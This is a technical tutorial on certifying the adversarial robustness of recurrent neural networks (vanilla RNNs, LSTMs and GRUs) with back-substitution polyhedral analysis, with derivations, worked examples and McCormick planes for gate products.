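# Verifying recurrent neural networks with back-substitution polyhedral analysis

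## Recurrent networks, robustness certificates and back-substitution

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one frame at a time, where a frame might be a slice of audio, a word vector or a strip of an image. After each frame, it passes a vector called the hidden state to the next step. Every step uses the same weights, so one trained network can handle sequences of different lengths. Applications of RNNs include speech recognition, machine translation and the classification of motion-sensor data.

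Like other neural networks, RNNs can be fooled by a small, deliberately chosen change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen et al., 2020) cites attacks that added faint noise to recordings and succeeded every time against DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text engine. Its running example is a spoken "stop" that a classifier mistakes for "go". A network that resists known attacks may still fail against a better one, so robustness verification aims to prove that the classification of a given input stays the same under any change up to a given size. Back-substitution is a technique for finding such proofs. Researchers developed it for feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once through a fixed stack of layers, and extended it to recurrent networks from 2019 on.

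### Recurrent cells

Let $x^{(t)}$ be the frame at step $t$, with $t$ running from 1 to $m$, and let $h^{(t)}$ be the hidden state after that step. The simplest cell, the vanilla RNN, computes

$$h^{(t)} = \tanh\left(W x^{(t)} + U h^{(t-1)} + b\right),$$

where $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices and $b$ is a vector of constants (biases). Another smooth, bounded function can stand in for tanh. After the last frame a classifier computes one score per class, $F = W_F h^{(m)} + b_F$, and outputs the class with the highest score. The quantity inside the tanh is the neuron's pre-activation. A verifier needs to bound its range, for reasons that come up below.

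A vanilla RNN overwrites its whole state at every step, which makes it hard to train on long sequences. Gated cells keep part of the old state and add new content to it. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) compared the designs at equal parameter counts. On raw speech sequences of length 8,000, the test loss (lower is better) was 7.62 for the vanilla tanh cell, 1.26 for the long short-term memory cell (LSTM) and 0.88 for the gated recurrent unit (GRU). On music data the three had similar losses. Verifying only vanilla RNNs would therefore leave out the cells that do best on hard sequences.

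The LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a cell state $c^{(t)}$ and the hidden state $h^{(t)}$. Its update is

$$\begin{aligned}
f_0^{(t)} &= W_f x^{(t)} + U_f h^{(t-1)} + b_f, \qquad & i_0^{(t)} &= W_i x^{(t)} + U_i h^{(t-1)} + b_i,\\
o_0^{(t)} &= W_o x^{(t)} + U_o h^{(t-1)} + b_o, \qquad & \tilde c_0^{(t)} &= W_{\tilde c}\, x^{(t)} + U_{\tilde c}\, h^{(t-1)} + b_{\tilde c},\\
c^{(t)} &= c^{(t-1)} \odot \sigma(f_0^{(t)}) + \tanh(\tilde c_0^{(t)}) \odot \sigma(i_0^{(t)}), \qquad & h^{(t)} &= \tanh(c^{(t)}) \odot \sigma(o_0^{(t)}).
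\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it works like turning a dial:

- The forget gate $\sigma(f_0)$ sets the fraction of the old cell state that survives.
- The candidate gate $\tanh(\tilde c_0)$ holds the proposed new content, between -1 and 1.
- The input gate $\sigma(i_0)$ sets how much of that content enters the cell state.
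- The output gate $\sigma(o_0)$ sets how much of the cell state shows in the hidden state.

(Some LSTMs, including the one that Chung and colleagues tested, also feed the cell state into the gates. The recurrent verifiers work with the version above.)

The GRU manages with one state vector and two gates. With bias terms, as *A Comparison of Adaptation Techniques and Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2018) has them, and with the subscript 0 marking a pre-activation as in the LSTM, the equations are

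$$\begin{aligned}
r_0^{(t)} &= b_r + U_r h^{(t-1)} + W_r x^{(t)}, \qquad & r^{(t)} &= \sigma(r_0^{(t)}),\\
z_0^{(t)} &= b_z + U_z h^{(t-1)} + W_z x^{(t)}, \qquad & z^{(t)} &= \sigma(z_0^{(t)}),\\
\tilde h_0^{(t)} &= b_h + U (r^{(t)} \odot h^{(t-1)}) + W x^{(t)}, \qquad & \tilde h^{(t)} &= \tanh(\tilde h_0^{(t)}),\\
h^{(t)} &= z^{(t)} \odot \tilde h^{(t)} + (1 - z^{(t)}) \odot h^{(t-1)}.
\end{aligned}$$

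The reset gate $r$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h$. When it is near 0, the cell behaves as if the current frame were the start of the sequence. The update gate $z$ sets the mix between the old state and the candidate. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced the GRU with the opposite convention for $z$, so that a large update gate keeps the old state instead of replacing it as above. It also applied the reset gate after the multiplication by $U$, and Chung and colleagues found that this variant performs as well as theirs.

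### The robustness question

Take a correctly classified sequence with frames $x_0^{(1)}, \dots, x_0^{(m)}$. In the threat model of Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, the first verifier with guarantees for LSTMs and GRUs, every frame may move within its own $l_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$:

$$\|x^{(t)} - x_0^{(t)}\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } t.$$

With $p = \infty$, $\epsilon$ limits the change to each coordinate. With $p = 2$ it limits the Euclidean length of the change to a frame, and with $p = 1$ the sum of the absolute changes. The limit applies to each frame separately, so the change to a sequence of $m$ frames can be as large as $m^{1/p}\epsilon$, which is about $3.7\epsilon$ for 14 frames and $p = 2$. Ko and colleagues also treat the case where only one chosen frame changes. This case suits text, where the least conspicuous attack may alter a single word, and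 it gives a separate radius for each frame. Ryou and colleagues use $p = \infty$ throughout.

Let $j$ be the correct class. The verifier must prove that $F_j(X) - F_i(X) > 0$ for every other class $i$ and every allowed sequence $X$. For each $i$, it computes a provable lower bound on this difference over all allowed sequences. If every bound is positive, no allowed sequence can change the classification.

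A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and incomplete if it may fail to certify a true one. Back-substitution verifiers are sound but incomplete. They give up completeness for speed, because finding the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input is NP-complete even for networks whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours for one example on a network with 300 neurons.

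A small example from Ryou and colleagues illustrates incompleteness. They try to prove $h_2 > h_1$ for one LSTM cell with two outputs and a single input $x$ between -1.2 and 1.2. Their first set of bounds yields only $h_2 - h_1 \ge -0.11$, which is too loose to prove the claim. Evaluating the cell directly shows that the claim is true, with a smallest difference of about 0.10 at $x = 1.2$. The slack, which is the distance between the computed bound and the true extreme, is about 0.21 here. Ryou and colleagues then refine their bounds for this particular claim and prove it.

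A proof that holds for real numbers may not hold for a program that rounds. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) count Reluplex among the earlier verifiers that are unsound for floating-point arithmetic.

The usual summary of a verifier's result is the certified radius, the largest $\epsilon$ for which it proves the classification unchanged. No formula gives this radius directly because the verifier's linear bounds depend on $\epsilon$, so verifiers search for it by bisection. For each $\epsilon$ they try, they recompute all bounds and test whether the correct class is guaranteed the highest score. They raise $\epsilon$ after a success and lower it after a failure until the remaining interval is small enough. Each success is a proof for that $\epsilon$, so stopping early makes the radius less precise but does not affect soundness.

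An attack that finds a misclassified sequence at distance $d$ shows that the true radius is at most $d$, whereas a certificate at $\epsilon$ shows that it is at least $\epsilon$. Ko and colleagues report both for LSTMs that classify images of handwritten digits. With four frames, 32 hidden units and $p = \infty$, the average certified radius was 0.0202 and the average size of the successful attack was 0.2546. The true average lies between these two values, which differ by a factor of more than twelve. Looseness in the verifier and weakness in the attack both widen the gap, but the two averages alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. The same table lists an estimate of 0.0765 from CLEVER, which samples gradients to estimate the radius. That estimate may well be closer to the true average, but it isn't guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound.

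### Back-substitution on a small network

Singh and colleagues' system, DeepPoly, attaches two kinds of constraint to each neuron $x_j$. One is an interval, $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$. The other is a pair of linear bounds in terms of earlier neurons:

$$\sum_{i<j} a_i x_i + b \;\le\; x_j \;\le\; \sum_{i<j} a_i' x_i + b'.$$

For an affine layer (a weighted sum plus a constant), the lower and upper expressions coincide, so the constraint is exact. The verifier loses precision only at nonlinear operations, which it relaxes with a line below the function and a line above it, both valid over the neuron's interval. If the interval of a ReLU's input runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line is $u(x-l)/(u-l)$, which joins the two end points of the curve. The lower line is either $0$ or $x$, whichever leaves the smaller area. DeepPoly keeps a single lower line because, with two, a sum over $p$ neurons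 with positive coefficients would have $2^p$ possible lower bounds.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with inputs $x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1]$, whose first neurons are

$$x_3 = x_1 + x_2, \quad x_4 = x_1 - x_2, \quad x_5 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3), \quad x_6 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4), \quad x_7 = x_5 + x_6.$$

Suppose the goal is an upper bound on $x_7$. With intervals alone, $x_3$ and $x_4$ lie in $[-2, 2]$, so $x_5$ and $x_6$ lie in $[0, 2]$ and $x_7$ can be at most 4. Back-substitution keeps the variables. The upper lines are $x_5 \le \tfrac12 x_3 + 1$ and $x_6 \le \tfrac12 x_4 + 1$, and inserting them gives

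$$x_7 \;\le\; \tfrac12 x_3 + \tfrac12 x_4 + 2 \;=\; \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2) + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The improvement comes from $x_2$ cancelling out, since it raises one neuron exactly as much as it lowers the other. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it bounds each neuron separately.

The bound of 3 still has slack, since the true maximum is 2. Each upper line touches its ReLU only at the inputs -2 and 2, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ can't both take one of these values, because $x_3 = 2$ forces $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and hence $x_4 = 0$. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the imprecision of back-substitution to this effect, in which lines that are individually as tight as possible can add up to a bound that never touches the function. The paper also reports that the method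 tends to lose much of its precision as the input region grows.

Signs matter in the substitution. When the verifier looks for an upper bound, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its lower line; for a lower bound the roles swap. So for $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$ the lower bound is $0 - (\tfrac12 x_4 + 1) = -\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - 1$, which is at least $-2$. In general, one step of lower-bounding $v + \sum_j w_j x_j$ replaces it with

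$$v + \sum_j \Big(\max(0, w_j)\cdot \text{lower}_j + \min(w_j, 0)\cdot \text{upper}_j\Big),$$

and the verifier repeats the step until only inputs remain.

Back-substitution helps most when applied to the robustness claim. In the example network, $x_9 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_7)$, $x_{10} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_8)$, and the two class scores are $x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ and $x_{12} = x_{10}$. Bounding each score separately, even by back-substitution, gives $x_{11} \in [1, 5.5]$ and $x_{12} \in [0, 2]$. These bounds allow $x_{11} - x_{12}$ to be as low as $-1$, so they don't prove robustness. Substituting into the difference cancels $x_{10}$ and leaves $x_9 + 1$. Since $x_7$ is never negative, $x_9 = x_7$ and the difference is at least 1, so the network predicts the same class on the whole input square.

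The verifier still needs intervals, because the relaxation of a nonlinear neuron is valid only over the range of its input. It must have pre-activation bounds for a neuron before it can choose the lines that bound the neuron's output, so it works through the network from front to back, running a back-substitution for every neuron. For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the total computation as order $m^2 n^3$.

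Their method, CROWN, computes the same kind of bound as DeepPoly. It also replaces each activation by a line chosen by the sign of the coefficient and carries the result back to the input, and for ReLU it uses the same smallest-area rule. The lines for sigmoid and tanh differ somewhat: CROWN uses tangents where DeepPoly fixes the slope from the derivatives at the interval's ends, so the two can return different numbers on the same network. CROWN also covers all $l_p$ balls in closed form. The maximum of a linear function $\lambda \cdot x + d$ over the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$ is

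$$\lambda \cdot x_0 + d + \epsilon \|\lambda\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

For the bound $x_1 + 2$ above, with $x_0 = 0$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $p = \infty$, this gives $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$ again. Zhang and colleagues report computing a certified bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### What recurrence adds

Two obstacles prevent this procedure from being applied directly to a recurrent network. The first is that feed-forward verifiers assume all the uncertainty enters at the bottom layer, whereas an RNN receives a new uncertain frame at every step. Unrolling writes the network as $m$ copies of the same cell, but each copy still has its own uncertain input as well as the state from the previous copy.

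The gates are harder to handle. An LSTM computes three products per step for each entry of its state: forget gate times old cell state, input gate times candidate, and output gate times $\tanh(c)$. The GRU also has three, $r \odot h$, $(1-z) \odot h$ and $z \odot \tilde h$. Both factors in each product depend on the perturbed input, which Ko and colleagues call cross-nonlinearity. Lines in one variable can't bound such a product, and the natural replacement is a plane $A x + B y + C$ over two variables. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh have simple recipes for their bounding lines, but the surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ is neither convex nor concave, and Ryou and colleagues point out that its best bounding planes have no closed form. Some verifiers avoid back-substitution and instead propagate a set of possible states, such as a zonotope, forward through time.

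Evidence on how well these methods work comes from derivations, controlled comparisons and case studies. A derivation can prove that a bound holds for every input in the region, whatever the trained weights, and can explain how slack arises, but it doesn't show how large the slack is on a real network. Judging that requires controlled comparisons, which run several verifiers on the same networks, inputs and perturbation sizes and measure how much each one proves and how long it takes, though usually on models small enough for the slowest method to finish. Case studies apply a verifier to a realistic classifier, including steps such as audio preprocessing, and can show that useful certificates are possible there. Because the model, data and type of perturbation all change between case studies, a success in one is poor evidence about which part of the method was responsible.

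## Deriving linear bounds for an unrolled recurrent network

A vanilla RNN does not multiply two varying signals together, so the only difficulty it adds over a feedforward network is that uncertain input enters at every step. Ko and colleagues extend the CROWN recursion of Zhang and colleagues to handle this. The verifier still carries a linear expression from the output back to the start of the network, but at each step the expression gains a term for that step's frame. They derive the bounds for two steps and give the theorem for any number of steps in an appendix. They call time steps "layers", so the "14-layer" RNN in their experiments is one recurrent layer that reads 14 frames.

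### Lines for one step

Write $y^{(t)} = W x^{(t)} + U h^{(t-1)} + b$ for the pre-activations at step $t$ and $\phi$ for the activation function, so that $h^{(t)} = \phi(y^{(t)})$. Suppose for now that the verifier already knows an interval $[l_r^{(t)}, u_r^{(t)}]$ that contains $y_r^{(t)}$ for each of the $s$ hidden neurons $r$. It can then pick two lines with

$$\alpha_{L,r}^{(t)}\, v + \beta_{L,r}^{(t)} \;\le\; \phi(v) \;\le\; \alpha_{U,r}^{(t)}\, v + \beta_{U,r}^{(t)} \qquad \text{for all } v \in [l_r^{(t)}, u_r^{(t)}].$$

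For ReLU these are the same lines as in a feed-forward network. For tanh, the upper line that Zhang and colleagues use depends on where the interval lies:

- If the interval lies below zero, tanh is convex there, and the upper line is the chord joining the two end points of the curve.
- If it lies above zero, tanh is concave, and a tangent at any point of the interval will do.
- If it contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end point $(l, \tanh l)$ and touches the curve at a point $d \ge 0$, which solves $\frac{\tanh d - \tanh l}{d - l} = 1 - \tanh^2 d$. If $d$ falls beyond $u$, the chord takes over.

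On $[-1, 1]$, for example, $d$ is about 0.46 and the upper line is about $0.816\,v + 0.055$, which is 0.11 above the curve at $v = 1$. Because tanh is odd, rotating the upper line for $[-u, -l]$ by 180° about the origin gives a lower line for $[l, u]$.

### From the output back to the first frame

Let the row vector $c^{(t)}$ hold the coefficients of $h^{(t)}$ in the current bound on the score $F_j$. The verifier starts with $c^{(m)}$ equal to row $j$ of $W_F$. For an upper bound it then repeats the following for $t = m, m-1, \dots, 1$:

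1. For each neuron $r$, look at the sign of $c_r^{(t)}$. If it is non-negative, take the upper line, so $\lambda_r^{(t)} = \alpha_{U,r}^{(t)}$ and $\delta_r^{(t)} = \beta_{U,r}^{(t)}$. If it is negative, take the lower line.
2. Multiply each coefficient by the slope of its line, $\Lambda^{(t)} = c^{(t)} \odot \lambda^{(t)}$. This gives $c^{(t)} h^{(t)} \le \Lambda^{(t)} y^{(t)} + c^{(t)} \delta^{(t)}$.
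3. Insert the definition of $y^{(t)}$. The right-hand side becomes $\Lambda^{(t)} W x^{(t)} + \Lambda^{(t)} U h^{(t-1)} + \Lambda^{(t)} b + c^{(t)}\delta^{(t)}$.
4. Set aside the frame's own term $\Lambda^{(t)} W x^{(t)}$ and the constants, and continue with $c^{(t-1)} = \Lambda^{(t)} U$.

After step 1 of the sequence, the only hidden state left is the fixed initial state $h^{(0)}$, and the result is a linear function of the frames:

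$$F_j(X) \;\le\; c^{(0)} h^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \Lambda^{(t)} W x^{(t)} + \sum_{t=1}^{m}\left(\Lambda^{(t)} b + c^{(t)}\delta^{(t)}\right) + b_{F,j}.$$

It remains to maximise this over the allowed sequences. Each frame has its own ball, so the verifier can apply the closed form for a single ball (Hölder's inequality, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$) to each frame's term separately:

$$\gamma_j^U = c^{(0)} h^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{m}\left(\Lambda^{(t)} W x_0^{(t)} + \epsilon\,\|\Lambda^{(t)} W\|_q + \Lambda^{(t)} b + c^{(t)}\delta^{(t)}\right) + b_{F,j}.$$

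All the slack comes from the lines, because the maximisation is exact. This formula has $m$ terms in $\epsilon$, one for each input, while the feed-forward formula, with a single input, has one. For the lower bound $\gamma_j^L$, the verifier swaps the two lines in step 1 and subtracts the $\epsilon$ terms.

The upper and lower bounds generally need separate coefficient rows. If each neuron's upper and lower lines are parallel, however, the slope doesn't depend on the coefficient's sign, so one set of rows serves both bounds and halves the matrix work. Zhang and colleagues point this out for Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN that handles only ReLU. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, restate the recursion above and use parallel lines for ReLU, with a lower line of slope $u/(u-l)$ through the origin.

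The recursion works for any starting row, but the choice affects robustness certification. Ko and colleagues bound each score separately and certify the input when $\gamma_j^L \ge \gamma_i^U$ for every other class $i$. Ryou and colleagues instead back-substitute the difference between scores by starting from row $j$ of $W_F$ minus row $i$. Terms common to both scores then cancel, as in the feed-forward example. Bounding the differences takes one pass per competing class, no more than the separate bounds need.

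### Perturbing a single frame

The derivation also works with a separate limit $\epsilon_t$ for each frame, in which case the formula contains $\sum_t \epsilon_t \|\Lambda^{(t)} W\|_q$. If only frame $k$ may change, all the other $\epsilon_t$ are zero and only the term $\epsilon_k \|\Lambda^{(k)} W\|_q$ remains.

Besides removing terms from the bound, perturbing only frame $k$ leaves the hidden states before step $k$ fixed, so the verifier can compute them by running the network. The intervals after step $k$ also shrink, because only one frame adds uncertainty, and narrower intervals allow tighter lines. To get the full benefit, the verifier has to recompute the lines for the one-frame problem instead of reusing those computed when every frame is perturbed.

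Ko and colleagues ran this one-frame analysis on LSTMs that classify handwritten digits from a sequence of pen movements, where each frame gives the displacement from the previous point. Later points tended to have larger certified radii, which they explain by noting that a point's position affects only the points after it. The verifier might also contribute to this pattern, because a change to an early frame passes through more relaxed steps than a change to a late one, so its bound can loosen more. Looser bounds can't fully explain the radii, since the first point of a "1" had a relatively large one. In a "4", the points with small radii included those near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second, which do affect the overall shape. Still, a small certified radius for a frame is at best indirect evidence that the network is sensitive to that frame.

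### Pre-activation bounds and the cost of finding them

So far the intervals $[l^{(t)}, u^{(t)}]$ were simply given. The verifier has to compute them in order, from the first step to the last. At step 1 they are exact, because $y^{(1)}$ depends linearly on the first frame:

$$y_r^{(1)} \in U_{r,:} h^{(0)} + W_{r,:} x_0^{(1)} + b_r \pm \epsilon \|W_{r,:}\|_q.$$

These intervals determine the lines at step 1. The verifier can then bound $y_r^{(2)} = W_{r,:} x^{(2)} + U_{r,:} h^{(1)} + b_r$ by applying the same recursion with $U_{r,:}$ as the starting row. The resulting intervals determine the lines at step 2. The verifier repeats this for each later step $t$, running the recursion for $y_r^{(t)}$ back through steps $t-1, \dots, 1$. It can bound the scores only after it has the lines for all $m$ steps.

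To count the work, call it one step substitution each time the verifier inserts the cell's equation for some step into an expression. Bounding $y_r^{(t)}$ takes $t$ of them, for steps $t, t-1, \dots, 1$. Over the whole sequence this comes to

$$1 + 2 + \dots + m = \frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

for each hidden neuron, which is 10 for 4 frames and 105 for 14. The first insertion for each $y_r^{(t)}$ only reads off a row of $U$ and a row of $W$, so $m(m-1)/2$ of the substitutions involve actual matrix multiplication. Each of these multiplies a row of length $s$ by $U$ and by $W$, which takes $s(s+n)$ multiplications if a frame has $n$ entries. With $s$ neurons and two bounds each, the total is about $m(m-1)\,s^2(s+n)$. This grows like the feed-forward cost: quadratically in the number of steps and cubically in the width.

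For 14 frames of 56 numbers each and 32 hidden units, the formula gives about 16 million multiplications for one value of $\epsilon$, which is a small computation. Bounding the ten class scores adds little. The search for the certified radius repeats the computation for each value it tries, since a new $\epsilon$ changes the intervals at every step and therefore the lines. Gated cells need much more computation, mostly because the verifier must also find planes for the gate products.

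The verifier stores the matrices $U$ and $W$ only once, but it must repeat the back-substitution at each time step because the intervals and bounding lines differ. For example, the bounds on $y_r^{(5)}$ and $y_r^{(6)}$ start from the same row $U_{r,:}$, but the first multiplies it by the slopes of step 4 and the second by those of step 5. The verifier can reuse bounds when a sequence is extended. The pre-activations at step $t$ depend only on the first $t$ frames, so if $\epsilon$ stays the same, adding a frame leaves all the earlier bounds valid. The verifier then needs $m+1$ new substitutions per neuron and a new pass from the output, since the classifier now reads a different hidden state and the old certificate doesn't cover the longer sequence.

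The shared weights also affect precision. Let $D^{(t)}$ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes chosen at step $t$. The coefficients that reach the initial state are

$$c^{(0)} = (W_F)_{j,:}\, D^{(m)} U\, D^{(m-1)} U \cdots D^{(1)} U,$$

so the same matrix multiplies the expression at every step, and errors from the lines pass through it repeatedly.

One-frame certification needs a separate analysis for each frame, but the analyses for later frames are shorter. If only frame $k$ changes, the recursion can stop at step $k$ because the previous hidden state is a known vector. That leaves $j = m-k+1$ uncertain steps and $j(j+1)/2$ substitutions per neuron. The total over all frames is $m(m+1)(m+2)/6$ substitutions per neuron, or 560 for 14 frames, compared with 1,470 for running the full procedure 14 times.

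### A two-step example

Take a network with one hidden neuron, ReLU activation, both weights equal to 1, no bias and initial state 0:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + x_2), \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1].$$

The goal is an upper bound on $h_2 - h_1$, which limits how much the state can grow in the second step. The expression involves both hidden states, so the verifier adds the coefficient $-1$ for $h_1$ when the recursion reaches step 1.

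Interval arithmetic gives $h_1 \in [0, 1]$, then $h_1 + x_2 \in [-1, 2]$ and $h_2 \in [0, 2]$. Subtracting the smallest $h_1$ from the largest $h_2$ gives an upper bound of 2 on $h_2 - h_1$.

Back-substitution first needs lines for $h_1$. Its input $x_1$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so

$$0 \;\le\; h_1 \;\le\; \tfrac12 (x_1 + 1).$$

The smallest-area rule doesn't settle the lower line here, because $0$ and $x_1$ enclose equal areas. This derivation uses $0$.

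Next come the bounds on the second pre-activation, $y_2 = h_1 + x_2$. From above, $y_2 \le \tfrac12 (x_1 + 1) + x_2 \le 2$, and from below, $y_2 \ge 0 + x_2 \ge -1$. The interval is therefore $[-1, 2]$, the same as with interval arithmetic. The upper line for $h_2$ joins the points $(-1, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$:

$$h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac23 (y_2 + 1).$$

Inserting this line and then the definition of $y_2$ gives

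$$h_2 - h_1 \;\le\; \tfrac23 (h_1 + x_2 + 1) - h_1 \;=\; -\tfrac13 h_1 + \tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac23.$$

The coefficient of $h_1$ is negative, so an upper bound needs the lower line, $h_1 \ge 0$:

$$h_2 - h_1 \;\le\; \tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac23 \;\le\; \tfrac43.$$

The true maximum is 1. If $x_1 \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) \le 1$. If $x_1 > 0$, then $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 - h_1 = \max(-x_1, x_2) \le 1$. Back-substitution gives a tighter bound than interval analysis because it accounts for $h_1$ appearing in both terms, but its bound is still $\tfrac13$ too high.

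At $x_2 = 1$, where the bound reaches $\tfrac43$, the slack comes from two relaxations. The upper line exceeds the true $h_2$ by $\tfrac23(y_2 + 1) - y_2 = \tfrac13(1 - h_1)$, and replacing $-\tfrac13 h_1$ by $0$ adds another $\tfrac13 h_1$. Together they add up to $\tfrac13$ for every value of $h_1$. The upper line for $h_2$ is exact only when $h_1 = 1$, and the lower line for $h_1$ is exact only when $h_1 = 0$, so the two are never exact at the same time.

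Choosing other lines doesn't tighten the bound. At $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ the second neuron's input is exactly 1, and any line that stays above ReLU at both ends of $[-1, 2]$ is at least $\tfrac43$ there. Using $x_1$ as the lower line for $h_1$ loosens the bound to $\tfrac53$, and using Lin and Hong's parallel line, $\tfrac12 x_1$, loosens it to $\tfrac32$. A verifier that treats $y_2 \ge 0$ and $y_2 \le 0$ as separate cases gets the exact answer, since $h_2 - h_1$ equals $x_2$ in the first case and $-h_1$ in the second.

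The same network illustrates one-frame certification. Suppose the original input is $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ and only $x_1$ may vary. Then $y_2 = h_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$, where ReLU acts as the identity, so the difference is exactly 0. If only $x_2$ may vary, then $h_1 = 0$, $y_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, and the upper line $\tfrac12(y_2 + 1)$ gives a bound of 1.

| Inputs that may change | Intervals | Back-substitution | True maximum |
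|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 | 4/3 | 1 |
| only $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| only $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reusing the lines from the first row of the table would have given $\tfrac23$ when only $x_1$ moves and $\tfrac43$ when only $x_2$ moves. So here, all the precision gained when only $x_2$ moves comes from recomputing the lines.

### What the derivation guarantees

In exact arithmetic, the bounds hold for every sequence in the perturbation set, including those in which all the frames change at once. The proof is by induction over the steps. The intervals at step 1 are exact. If the intervals up to step $t-1$ are valid, then so are the lines chosen on them, and every inequality in the back-substitution for $y^{(t)}$ holds, so the intervals at step $t$ are valid too. The argument doesn't depend on how the network was trained, how accurate it is or how long the sequence is, but it doesn't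 limit how loose the bounds can be.

The induction requires each line to be valid over its whole interval. For tanh, this takes care even without rounding errors, because the tangent point $d$ has no closed form and a program has to approximate it. If the approximation is too large, the slope is too small and the line cuts through the curve. An approximation that is too small makes the line steeper than necessary but still valid, so a sound program should stop its search below $d$.

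Floating-point rounding is another gap between the theorem and a running program, and the main text of Ko and colleagues doesn't discuss it. Zhang and colleagues write their lines as $\alpha(v + \beta)$, so finding $\beta$ involves dividing by the slope. When the slope is close to 0, they suggest computing the product $\alpha\beta$ directly. This avoids numerical trouble, but it doesn't ensure that the rounded line is still a bound.

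Even the two-step example slightly violates the theorem's conditions. The nearest 64-bit number to $\tfrac23$ is slightly smaller than $\tfrac23$, so the stored upper line for $h_2$ falls about $10^{-16}$ short of the true value at $y_2 = 2$. This is harmless with a slack of $\tfrac13$. Rounding is a bigger concern for the certified radius, because the bisection moves $\epsilon$ to the point where the margin between the classes is almost zero. I expect the effect on published average radii to be negligible, since these are around 0.02 and have four decimals, but a certificate at the very edge of the search is not a strict proof. To make it strict, a program can keep a small interval for every coefficient and constant and round its ends outward after each operation. Requiring a margin well above the expected rounding error takes less computation and makes a false certificate unlikely, but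 not impossible.

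## Deriving planes that bound products of gates

The gate products in an LSTM or GRU have the form $\sigma(x)\,y$ or $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are two neurons that vary with the input. A line in $y$ alone would have to hold for every value the gate can take, so it would discard the verifier's information about $x$. A plane $Ax + By + C$ keeps a term for each factor. Back-substitution can then carry both terms to the input, where they may cancel with other terms.

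### McCormick planes

The simplest planes come from multiplying out an inequality. Let the two factors be $a \in [a_l, a_u]$ and $b \in [b_l, b_u]$, with widths $w_a = a_u - a_l$ and $w_b = b_u - b_l$. Since $a - a_l$ and $b - b_l$ are never negative, neither is their product, and expanding $(a - a_l)(b - b_l) \ge 0$ gives a lower plane for $ab$. The other three pairs of end points work the same way:

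$$\begin{aligned}
ab &\ge b_l\, a + a_l\, b - a_l b_l, \qquad & ab &\ge b_u\, a + a_u\, b - a_u b_u,\\
ab &\le b_u\, a + a_l\, b - a_l b_u, \qquad & ab &\le b_l\, a + a_u\, b - a_u b_l.
\end{aligned}$$

These are the McCormick planes, a standard tool in optimisation. The gap between $ab$ and the first lower plane is $(a - a_l)(b - b_l)$. It is zero on the edges $a = a_l$ and $b = b_l$ and largest at the opposite corner, where it equals $w_a w_b$.

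Averaging the two lower planes gives another valid lower plane, with gap

$$\tfrac12 (a - a_l)(b - b_l) + \tfrac12 (a_u - a)(b_u - b).$$

This expression is linear in each variable separately, so its maximum is at a corner. It equals $\tfrac12 w_a w_b$ at $(a_l, b_l)$ and $(a_u, b_u)$ and zero at the other two corners, so the maximum gap is half that of a single McCormick plane.

No single lower plane can do better. A plane's values at opposite corners of a rectangle have the same sum on both diagonals. A lower plane is at most $a_l b_u$ and $a_u b_l$ at the corners of one diagonal, so its values at the other two corners also sum to at most $a_l b_u + a_u b_l$. The product's values at those two corners sum to $a_l b_l + a_u b_u$, which is larger by exactly $w_a w_b$. The gaps there therefore total at least $w_a w_b$, so one of them is at least $w_a w_b / 2$.

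Suppose a forget gate $a$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8 and the old cell state $b$ lies between -1 and 1. The two lower planes for $ab$ are $-a + 0.3b + 0.3$ and $a + 0.8b - 0.8$, each with a maximum gap of 1. Their average is $0.55b - 0.25$, with a maximum gap of 0.5. The average doesn't depend on $a$ because the range of $b$ is symmetric around zero.

Averaging the two planes reduces the worst-case gap but not the mean gap. Over a uniform spread of points in the box, the mean gap is $\tfrac14 w_a w_b$ for either plane and for every mixture of them. A verifier that picks planes by the volume between plane and surface therefore rates all mixtures equally, which matters in the example at the end of this section.

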